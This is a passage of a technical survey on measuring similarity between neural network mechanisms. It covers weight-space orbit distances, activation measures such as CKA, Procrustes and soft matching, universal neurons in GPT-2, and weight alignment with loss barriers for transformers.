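Large networks have too many paths for the path distance to be computed directly. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number at about 10⁵³ for ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier. Gonon and colleagues instead use a single pass through each network to compute the sum of the absolute values of all its path products. The difference between two networks' sums equals the path distance if one network is a pruned copy of the other (a copy with some weights set to zero). For separately trained networks, the difference is only a lower bound on the path distance, and it can be zero even when the networks are very different. The method also does not cover attention.

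For attention heads, the QK and OV matrices are already invariant products. Once we use them in place of the four original matrices, the remaining symmetries are head reorderings and the shared rotation of the residual stream. Both preserve distances between matrices, so the orbit construction works again. In principle, this gives a metric for transformers of the same shape that have GELU neurons and no RoPE. Computing it requires searching for the permutations and the rotation together.

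A canonical form avoids the search by choosing one representative of each orbit according to a fixed rule, such as sorting the neurons by their first incoming weight. The distance between representatives is always a metric, but it can jump when the weights change slightly. For example, suppose one network's neurons have incoming weights (1.00, 0) and (1.01, 9), and another network differs only in having 1.02 in place of 1.00. The networks are 0.02 apart, but sorting puts their neurons in opposite orders, so the sorted lists are about 12.7 apart.

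A better rule for choosing the canonical form would not remove these jumps. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that no continuous canonical form exists for reordering two or more vectors that have at least two coordinates each. Sorting single numbers is continuous, but a neuron usually has many weights. They proved the same for rotations and reflections whenever there are more vectors than dimensions. A transformer layer with 3,072 neurons writing to a stream of width 768 easily meets that condition. The orbit distance doesn't jump in this way, because it is never larger than the ordinary distance.

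We can also measure a change of weights by its effect on the outputs. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines such a metric from a network's outputs on its training sample. Small moves along an orbit, including rescalings, then have length zero, but the metric depends on the sample.

### Two lists of requirements

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose three criteria for a score that compares mechanisms: it should depend only on the models and not on any dataset, it should stay the same under any change of weights that preserves the network's function, and it should take little computation even for the largest networks. The last criterion excludes methods whose computation grows exponentially, as well as random sampling, where halving the error takes about four times as many samples. In their view, ordinary neural networks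 do not seem to allow a measure that meets all three criteria, so they designed theirs, tensor similarity, for networks built from polynomials.

Tensor similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's, so relu(x) and 2·relu(x) have a similarity of 1. This is reasonable for an internal component whose scale a later layer can absorb, but less so for a language model's final scores. If a model is choosing between two words whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring word has a probability of 73%. Doubling both scores raises this to 88%.

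The score is a cosine, and taking its arccosine gives a metric, because the resulting angle obeys the triangle inequality, as Williams and colleagues prove. Subtracting the score from 1 does not give a metric, because the result can violate that inequality. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart by this measure, but the outer pair is 1 apart, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29.

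Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, started from a different problem. They wanted to predict whether an image classifier would stay accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches instead of photographs. For each class, such as "dog", they extract one circuit per kind of image, or domain, and compare the circuits with a measure called the Circuit Alignment Score. They argue that any measure suited to this purpose needs three properties:

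- **Sensitivity to rerouting.** It must distinguish networks that compute the same function through different circuits.
- **Separate treatment of classes.** It must keep the similarity between circuits for the same class apart from the similarity between circuits for different classes.
- **Monotone response.** If a change makes same-class circuits less similar and different-class circuits more similar, the score must not rise.

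### Testing the impossibility theorems

Banerjee and colleagues support each requirement with an impossibility theorem. The theorems use a graph kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two graphs, here from 0 to 1. They call a network robust between two domains if its same-class circuits score above some threshold and its different-class circuits score below a lower one. This definition depends on the circuits' graphs and doesn't take the network's accuracy into account.

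The rerouting theorem states that any measure based on activations gives the same score to some robust network and some non-robust one. The proof reroutes a network's computation through other neurons without changing its outputs on the original images. The activations in the last hidden layer, the only ones the proof considers, stay the same, but the two graphs differ according to the kernel. This shows that such a measure can disagree with the kernel, but not that the rerouted network is less accurate on sketches.

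The rerouted network could be less accurate on sketches, since the proof guarantees equal outputs only on the original images. But then the two networks compute different functions, and comparing their activations on sketches could reveal the difference. This limitation comes from the choice of test images, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' first criterion addresses. If the two networks' outputs agree on every possible image, they are equally accurate and there is no drop in accuracy to predict.

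The theorem is also too broad, because it covers every measure based on activations. The networks a + relu(b − a) and b + relu(a − b) from earlier have the same outputs but different hidden activations, so a measure that compares hidden activations can distinguish them.

To link their definition of robustness with accuracy, the authors argue that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have robust circuits. They accept that the circuits for one class may differ between domains by redundant rerouting, but assume that the kernel respects functional equivalence, so rerouting lowers similarity only slightly. Their impossibility theorem, however, needs a kernel for which rerouting can reduce similarity almost to zero. Elsewhere they require the kernel to give a score of 1 to graphs that match apart from "functionally redundant rerouting." Under that requirement, the rerouted network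 in the theorem counts as robust, and the proof fails.

The argument that accuracy implies robustness also has a gap. It gives same-class similarity a lower bound above 0 and different-class similarity an upper bound below 1. Robustness requires the same-class lower bound to be higher than the different-class upper bound, but the proofs don't rule out a same-class lower bound of 0.2 and a different-class upper bound of 0.8.

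The theorem on classes is sounder. Suppose the similarities between two classes' circuits in two domains are

( 0.9 0.1 )
( 0.1 0.9 ),

with same-class pairs on the diagonal. If the two classes exchange circuits in the second domain, the 0.9s and 0.1s trade places. The average of all four numbers is still 0.5, so a measure that ignores their positions can't detect the exchange. The paper's first construction for the proof does not work, as the authors themselves note, because it changes the set of numbers, but rearranging the numbers does.

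This requirement applies only when the circuits come with matching labels. A single score can also hide the information the requirement is meant to provide. The Circuit Alignment Score is the average same-class similarity minus the average different-class similarity, so a same-class average of 0.9 and a different-class average of 0.5 give 0.4, as do averages of 0.6 and 0.2. Telling these cases apart requires reporting both averages.

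The theorem on monotone response comes close to restating its assumption. It assumes that a measure sometimes gives a higher score to a table of similarities that is worse in every respect, and concludes that the measure will sometimes rank circuits wrongly. The only extra step is the claim that circuits exist for any such table, which is too strong. If one circuit perfectly matches two others under a cosine-like kernel, those two must also match each other, so some tables are impossible. Monotone response is still a sensible requirement, with or without the theorem.

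Trained networks provide better evidence that activation measures can miss differences in mechanism. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes networks trained on handwritten digits that matched on measures of what their activations collectively encode. The networks still differed in how selectively their neurons responded, in circuit structure and in robustness to unfamiliar inputs. This supports comparing circuits, but it doesn't show that the circuit differences caused the differences in robustness.

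### Sameness of function and sameness of mechanism

Even with better proofs, the two lists could not be combined into one score, because Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want two routes to the same function to count as identical and Banerjee and colleagues want them to count as different. The distance between the two networks that compute the larger of a and b would have to be zero under the first list and greater than zero under the second.

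The orbit distance falls between these positions. It is zero only if the two networks compute the same function, but it can also be positive for networks that do. The two maximum networks, for example, are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, counting the weights on the direct path. That distance is an error if we are comparing functions, but a finding if we are comparing mechanisms.

Computer scientists have long faced the question of when two programs implement the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which both sort a list but are different algorithms. It finds many possible definitions of sameness between two extremes, treating every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs that compute the same function as one. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures the intuitive idea of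 "the same algorithm". If that is right, no theorem will identify the one correct distance between mechanisms, and researchers will have to choose a standard that suits their purpose. Matching functions may be enough for someone checking whether a simplified model can replace the original, but someone who plans to remove a component also needs to know how the model computes its function.

### Networks of different shapes

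So far both networks have had the same number of neurons and layers. When widths differ, Williams and colleagues suggest padding the smaller network's activations with zeros, or using principal component analysis to reduce both networks' activations to the same number of dimensions. Padding also works for weights, since a neuron whose weights are all zero does nothing. The resulting distance is still a metric, but it handles split neurons badly.

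Suppose one network computes relu(x) with a single neuron, and another uses n identical neurons that each contribute 1/n of the output. Padding the first network's list of products with zeros gives (1, 0, …, 0), while the second network's list is (1/n, …, 1/n). The distance between them is √(1 − 1/n), which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.995 for a hundred. A network that always outputs zero is at distance 1 from the first network. By this measure, spreading a computation over many neurons is almost as large a change as deleting it. Merging identical neurons first would fix this example, but trained networks may spread a computation over neurons that are only roughly alike.

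Differences in depth are harder to handle, because a layer in one network may have no counterpart in the other. We can avoid this problem by comparing something that doesn't refer to layers, such as the overall function or a more abstract description of the circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* maps circuits from different architectures to simpler representations and measures the distance between those. This distance is a pseudometric, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between different objects. That is acceptable if the objects differ only in details we meant to ignore. The orbit distance is also a pseudometric on weights, and becomes a metric only when we treat each orbit as one object.

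Separately trained networks will rarely match exactly, so a useful distance also has to show how close two circuits are. Small changes to a circuit should produce small distances, and canonical forms cannot guarantee this. It also helps if the distance means something beyond ranking pairs of circuits by similarity. The path distance does, because it bounds how far the outputs can differ. A large path distance is harder to interpret, since two networks with different internal routes may still have identical outputs.

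Finally, a comparison has to specify which differences it ignores. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) sorts existing measures for programs by the modifications they ignore, and measures for circuits can be sorted the same way. Reordering neurons, splitting one into several, moving a computation to another layer and replacing b − a with a − b can all preserve a network's function. An orbit distance based on permutations ignores only the reordering, while a comparison of functions ignores all four.

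## Comparing activations on shared inputs

A common way to compare two networks is to run both on the same inputs, such as sentences or images, and compare their activations. Researchers can then match the activations by input, even though the two networks' neurons don't come in a matching order.

Suppose we give two networks the same M inputs and record Nx neurons in one and Ny in the other. The recorded activations form an M × Nx matrix X and an M × Ny matrix Y. Each row holds a network's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean before comparing the matrices, since the next layer's biases can absorb a constant offset.

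### CKA, Procrustes and soft matching

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching the columns at all. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing inputs within each network instead. The dot product of two rows of X measures how similarly the first network responds to two inputs, and the M × M matrix XXᵀ holds these products for every pair. YYᵀ does the same for the second network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. For centred activations it equals

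CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two similarity matrices are proportional, and 0 if no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change CKA, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ for any rotation Q. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it either. Other invertible linear maps can, which Kornblith and colleagues intended. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an invertible map can generally turn its activations into those of any other such layer, so a measure unaffected by all invertible maps would give every pair of these layers the same score.

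As Williams and colleagues point out, CKA doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Its arccosine does, as with tensor similarity.

The Procrustes distance looks for the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q.

This is the orbit distance from the previous section, applied to activations instead of weights, so it is a metric. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, give an equivalent formula that also works for unequal widths,

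d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*),

where ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. They also proved that this distance depends only on XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA and Procrustes therefore draw on the same information, but the relationship between their values is loose, and one cannot stand in for the other.

If we allow only permutations instead of all rotations, we get the best-permutation distance, which pairs each neuron with exactly one neuron in the other network. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying all N! orderings, but both networks must have the same width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners. If xᵢ is column i of X and yⱼ is column j of Y, then

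d(X, Y)² = the smallest value of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where P has no negative entries, each of its rows adds up to 1/Nx and each of its columns to 1/Ny. We can think of P as a delivery plan. Every neuron in the first network ships an equal share of the goods, every neuron in the second receives an equal share, and the cost of a delivery depends on how different the two neurons' responses are. When both networks have N neurons, splitting brings no advantage, and the soft matching distance is the best-permutation distance divided by √N.

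Soft matching handles split neurons better than padding does. A hundred copies of a neuron have the same activations as the original, so the soft matching distance between the copies and the original is 0, whereas padding gave 0.995.

A simpler approach matches each neuron to its most correlated partner in the other network and averages the correlations. Khosla and Williams show that this can mislead. Take two networks of three neurons each, with no correlation between the two networks, and a third network that contains copies of all six neurons. Each small network scores a perfect 1 against the large one, although the two small networks score 0 against each other. The soft matching score, which averages correlations under the best plan P, is 0.5 for each small network against the large one.

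### Activations rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose two networks with two neurons each receive two inputs. In the first network, each neuron responds to one input only, so its activations form the identity matrix. The second network's activations are the same matrix rotated by 45 degrees:

X = ( 1 0 )  Y = ( √½ −√½ )
  ( 0 1 )    ( √½  √½ )

Rotating Y back gives X, so the Procrustes distance is 0, and CKA is 1. (The example leaves out centring, which would make CKA equal to 1 for almost any two networks when there are only two inputs.)

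The best-permutation distance uses whichever of the two orderings of Y's columns gives the smaller sum of squared differences. In the original order, the sum is 2(1 − √½)² + 2·½ = 4 − 2√2 ≈ 1.17. With the columns swapped, it is 4. The distance is therefore √(4 − 2√2) ≈ 1.08, and the soft matching distance is 1.08/√2 ≈ 0.77.

If X and Y are the sums that two neurons receive before a ReLU, then, as in the earlier ReLU example, the rotation doesn't cancel. ReLU replaces the −√½ in Y with 0, so the second network's responses to the two inputs have a dot product of ½ instead of 0, and no rotation can line them up with X. The better answer is therefore 1.08 for a neuron layer and 0 for the residual stream, where the rotation does cancel.

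The symmetries of the different parts of a transformer suggest the following choices:

| Activations | Changes to ignore | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GELU neurons | Reordering | Best permutation or soft matching |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive rescaling | Soft matching of correlations |
| Residual stream | One shared rotation | Procrustes or CKA |
| Values inside an attention head | Any invertible matrix | None of these; compare what the head writes to the stream |

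Procrustes and CKA are too lenient when applied to the residual stream one layer at a time, because they allow a different rotation at every layer, while the symmetry allows only one for the whole network. Stacking the activations from all layers into one tall matrix before fitting Q enforces a single rotation.

### Do separately trained networks share axes?

Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether separately trained image classifiers develop similar individual neurons, or only activations that are similar after a rotation. They measured the soft matching score while gradually rotating one network's activations towards a random orientation. If the original axes were arbitrary, the score would stay level.

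Instead it fell steadily, in both early and late layers, for two copies of the classifier ResNet20 with different starting weights, for ResNet20 and a different architecture (VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of images. The neurons were more alike than chance would predict, though far from identical. CKA and Procrustes could not have detected this, since neither changes under rotation.

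In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found a small effect of this kind in the residual stream of language models, even though no nonlinear function singles out the axes there. They compared Pythia-160M with other language models on 627 sentences, matching each coordinate of one model's stream to the most correlated coordinate of the other's. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. But they did much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find.

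In Pythia models the difference was close to zero before training and grew as training went on. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. The rotation symmetry still holds, so Procrustes is still appropriate for testing whether two streams could serve the same function, although it discards a slight regularity in how trained models use their coordinates.

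### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that recur in separately trained language models. They ran five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds on 100 million tokens of text. For each feed-forward neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, roughly a rotation. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

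In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the 0.5 threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. They also chose favourable conditions by comparing models that shared an architecture and training data.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, some neurons responded to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Others tracked the position in the text, the previous token or a topic such as medicine. Some had recognisable effects on the output, such as making the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050.

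A follow-up by Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, traced when such neurons appear. It used five GPT2-small models at three points in training and a smaller sample of 5 million tokens:

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

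Most of the universal neurons were thus in place by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because Nandan and colleagues compared models pair by pair instead of averaging a neuron's correlations over four models. The table also shows how much the share of universal neurons depends on the threshold.

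Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. They report that zeroing all the other neurons instead changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT2-small can do without about 94% of its feed-forward neurons. That result is surprising enough to need replication before anyone concludes that the predictions depend mainly on the universal neurons.

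*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes matching neurons by when they are active instead of by correlation, for ReLU networks of the same architecture. The paper is a single-author draft with unfinished citations.

### Shared features in different neurons

Two networks may share many features even if only a small share of their neurons are universal. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each neuron helps represent several features, which is called superposition. The neurons in two networks may then represent the same features in different combinations.

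Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how superposition affects matching scores. If one neuron responds to a single feature and its counterpart mixes n uncorrelated features equally, their correlation is 1/√n. This is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. At 0.5, the neuron would fail the GPT-2 test even before the baseline was subtracted.

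They also trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their starting weights, but they mixed their shared features differently. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. Matching these features instead of the neurons sharply raised the soft matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for the 8-neuron networks, possibly because they had fewer features in common.

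Rotation-invariant measures can also lead to the opposite mistake, because they can give high similarity scores to networks whose neurons are organised differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* demonstrates this with a controlled change to the handwritten-digit networks mentioned earlier, adding a term to the training objective that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Over 20 training runs of each kind, CKA was 0.976 both between ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialised ones. A similarity score based on Procrustes fell from 0.950 to 0.941, which was not a significant change, but a measure of how the neurons' response patterns are arranged relative to one another fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

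The evidence that this reorganisation affected behaviour is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. The experiment shows that a measure that ignores rotations in a layer of neurons can miss this kind of reorganisation. It is not evidence against comparing activations in general, since the measure that detected the change also uses activations.

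### The choice of inputs

All these measures depend on which inputs we use. A small example, adapted from *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026), shows how much. The first network has two inputs and four ReLU neurons, whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 and point right, up, left and down. In the second network, all four vectors are rotated by 45 degrees. With suitable outgoing weights, both networks reproduce their input exactly, because relu(a) − relu(−a) = a, so they compute the same function.

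Suppose both networks receive four inputs that also point right, up, left and down. In the first network, each input activates one neuron. In the second, each activates two neurons, and neighbouring inputs share one of these neurons. The dot product between neighbouring inputs' activations is therefore 0 in the first network and ½ in the second. After centring, the Procrustes distance is 1 and CKA is about 0.82, even though the networks compute the same function. If we use only the inputs that point right and left, the Procrustes distance is 0.

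The measured distance also depends on the number of inputs. Williams and colleagues found that their rotation-invariant distance between the convolutional layers of image classifiers was still rising after they had used all 10,000 images in a standard test set. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a random sample gives the right value on average. They propose a related distance that has one.

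A few inputs can also dominate the result. When de Varda and colleagues averaged activations over each sentence, they had to leave out the first token, and sometimes the last, because the activations of these tokens were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the scores. CKA and Procrustes give the most weight to directions in which activations vary most, so a circuit that writes a small but decisive signal to the residual stream may barely affect either measure.

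### Restricting the comparison to a circuit

Recording only a circuit's own components avoids that last problem. For attention heads, one can compare how strongly each position in a prompt attends to every other. These attention patterns need no rotation because the positions are the same in both networks, and only the order of the heads is arbitrary.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied this method to GPT-style models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, training up to 50 copies of each architecture. They averaged the cosine similarity between two heads' patterns over the prompts, then matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The scores fell sharply as prompts grew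 from 5 to 50 tokens, so a claim that two models share a head must specify the prompts used.

Two heads can also score high without doing the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often direct all their attention to the first token, which largely switches them off. Two heads that do this on most prompts will get a high score even if they behave differently on the rest. Even heads with identical attention patterns can have different OV matrices.

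Even if we record every component on every possible input, we can't tell from activations how the components are connected. Suppose neuron a computes relu(x), and neuron b in the next layer produces the output. In one network b computes relu(a), while in the other it reads x directly from the residual stream and computes relu(x). Since relu(relu(x)) = relu(x), each neuron has the same activation in both networks for every x, and every measure in this section gives a perfect match. But removing neuron a reduces the first network's output to zero and has no effect on the second. To tell the two circuits apart, we have to intervene on a component or examine the weights.

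## Aligning the weights of separately trained networks

To compare the weights of two networks, we first have to undo the symmetries that separate them. Most methods for doing this come from research on a conjecture about training, which says that separately trained networks reach essentially the same solution once symmetries are accounted for. To test it, researchers train two networks, A and B, from different random starts and search for the symmetry T that best matches B to A. They then blend the weights, (1 − λ)A + λT(B), for values of λ from 0 to 1, and measure the loss L (the error that training tries to reduce) of each blend. The loss barrier is

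the largest value of L((1 − λ)A + λT(B)) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)].

Some papers subtract the plain average of the two networks' losses instead, which makes little difference when the networks perform equally well.

The network 3·relu(x1) + relu(2·x2) shows why alignment matters. If we average its weights with those of a copy whose two neurons are swapped, we combine each neuron with the other one. Both neurons then have incoming weights (½, 1) and outgoing weight 2, so the averaged network computes 4·relu(½x1 + x2). For the input (1, −1), both original networks output 3, but the averaged network outputs 0. If we swap the copy's neurons back first, every weighted average of the two networks is identical to the original, so the barrier is zero.

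### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, searched only over permutations of neurons and tried three methods. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike on the same data. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no data. The third method, which is much slower, uses training to find a permutation that lowers the loss of the network made by averaging the two networks' weights. Weight matching usually took between seconds and a few minutes, and its results were nearly as good as the third method's.

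Weight matching eliminated the barrier between ResNet20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only when the networks were many times wider than usual. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that permutations were probably only part of the explanation.

### Matching two transformers

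Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to transformers by also allowing rotations of the residual stream. They first rewrote LayerNorm as RMSNorm, so that the stream could rotate freely, and then looked for three kinds of match.

The first is a single rotation for the whole stream. They stack the weights that read from or write to the stream into one tall matrix for each network, R_A and R_B, with one column per stream coordinate. They then choose the rotation O that minimises

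‖R_A − R_B O‖².

This is the Procrustes calculation from the previous section, with weights in place of activations. It has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of R_Bᵀ R_A is UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is O = UVᵀ.

Next, they match the attention heads in each layer. After rotating the second network into the first one's coordinates, they compute a cost for pairing head i of the first network with head j of the second:

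C(i, j) = ‖QKᵢ − QKⱼ‖² + ‖OVᵢ − OVⱼ‖².

The mismatch between two heads is computed from their QK and OV products, so it does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head. With eight heads per layer, comparing every head in one network with every head in the other gives an 8 × 8 table, and a standard assignment algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

Finally, they match the neurons in each feed-forward layer. The score for a pair of neurons is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights, again after the rotation. The assignment algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total score.

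The best rotation depends on which neurons correspond, and matching the neurons depends on the rotation. Theus and colleagues therefore repeat the steps, and in their tests on image models the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

### Why the search is only approximate

Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best permutations for all layers at once is NP-hard if the network has at least two hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a match within a fixed factor of the best one either.

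A small example shows how a search that adjusts one layer at a time can fail. Suppose two networks each have two hidden layers of two neurons, and each neuron in the first layer connects only to the neuron in the same position in the second. These connections have weights 2 and 1 in one network and 1 and 2 in the other, and all the input and output weights are 1. Swapping the neurons in both layers of the second network makes the two networks identical, so their true distance is 0. But swapping only one layer raises the squared distance from 2 to 10, so the search makes no swaps and returns a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41.

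Theus and colleagues describe their feed-forward matching as NP-hard too. It is difficult because it requires choosing the rotation and the permutations together. With the rotation fixed, it is an ordinary assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly.

### Learned matching

Weight matching makes the weights similar without testing whether blends of the two networks perform well. Learned matching starts from the rotation and permutations found by weight matching. At each training step, it blends the two networks with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, measures the blend's loss on a batch of data, and adjusts the rotation and permutations to reduce that loss. This changes only the second network's coordinates and the order of its components, so its function stays the same.

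Theus and colleagues tested these methods on small Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and on two reduced GPT-2 models with six layers each. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
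| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows show how much the rotation contributes. For GPT-2, a barrier remains after alignment. The loss rises by 0.41, so the blend assigns the correct next token about a third less probability on average (using the geometric mean). Without alignment, the probability falls by a factor of about 77.

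Learned matching mainly corrected the rotation and hardly changed the permutations that weight matching had found. When it started from the weight-matching solution, the barrier on CIFAR-10 disappeared within one or two passes through the data, but without that starting point a barrier remained after 15 passes.

### Different widths, position encodings and larger models

Theus and colleagues also aligned Vision Transformers whose streams had different widths, 256 and 512. They used a rectangular matrix that embeds the smaller stream in the larger one and preserves lengths, instead of a square rotation. With learned matching, blends near the larger model had no extra loss, but the loss rose noticeably near the smaller one. This still counts as a barrier under the usual definition, which uses the worst blend on the whole path. The method also cannot match networks with different numbers of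 layers.

In their 2026 paper on rotary position encoding (RoPE), Tran and colleagues tested whether the type of position encoding affects connectivity. They reset some layers of a trained model to random weights, retrained only those layers several times, and aligned the results. RoPE leaves fewer symmetries inside each head, so there are fewer ways to align the queries and keys. The reported barriers differ little between the two encodings, although they state in the abstract that connectivity depends crucially on position encoding. When they retrained only the first attention layer on CIFAR-10, alignment reduced the barrier to 8.7% of its original size with ordinary position encoding and 9.2% with RoPE. On DBPedia, a text-classification task, the figures were 7.1% and 7.4%. These differences are much smaller than the variation between pairs of models.

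The amount of the model they retrained mattered more. When they reset only the attention layers or the first transformer layer, connectivity appeared in nearly all the tests. When they reset the entire model, connectivity appeared only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or three large text collections. They suggest that the loss becomes too complicated at that scale. But their method does not search for a rotation of the residual stream, so it may have missed a better alignment.

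Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, did include the rotation and trained the coordinate changes inside each head. They let both networks change coordinates instead of only one, which adds no new alignments but makes good ones easier to find. They used pairs of publicly released models. In the Pythia pairs, one model had trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed.

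| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching on both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

Weight matching had worked fairly well on small transformers, but it barely aligned the networks here. Researchers who compare large models using weight matching alone could therefore measure a large difference simply because the alignment failed.

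### The barrier as a distance

The barrier depends on the data used to measure it. Li and Shen trained and tested their language-model alignments on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The barrier for Pythia-1B was only 0.23 on WikiText, but on SciQ, a set of science questions, the aligned blend scored 64.4%, compared with 83.9% for the original model. Training the alignments on WikiText probably also makes the barrier look smaller than it is. Some blends predicted WikiText better than either original model, perhaps because the search could adapt the blends to that text but could not change what the original models compute.

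The barrier measures only the worst blend, so it doesn't reflect such improvements. They occur in image classifiers too. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found that mixing about 10% of an aligned network into another raised the accuracy of wide ResNet20 networks by an average of 0.18 percentage points.

Barriers can nevertheless reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of the language model BERT that were trained from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some copies relied on shared words, and so tended to accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". Others took sentence structure into account. Barriers were low within each group and high between the groups, even on ordinary test sentences.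 The paper sorted the models using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the path between two models. The convexity gap separated the groups better than the plain barrier did, but the ordinary distance between the weights worked about as well as the convexity gap.

Neither the barrier nor the convexity gap obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a single neuron computes v·relu(ux) and the correct output is always 0. The weight settings (u, v) = (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) all give zero error. Blending the first with the second, or the second with the third, always gives an output of 0, so both barriers are zero. But halfway between the first and the third, the weights are (½, ½) and the neuron outputs ¼ when x = 1. With squared error on that input, the barrier is 1/16. Reordering neurons can't lower it, because there is only one.

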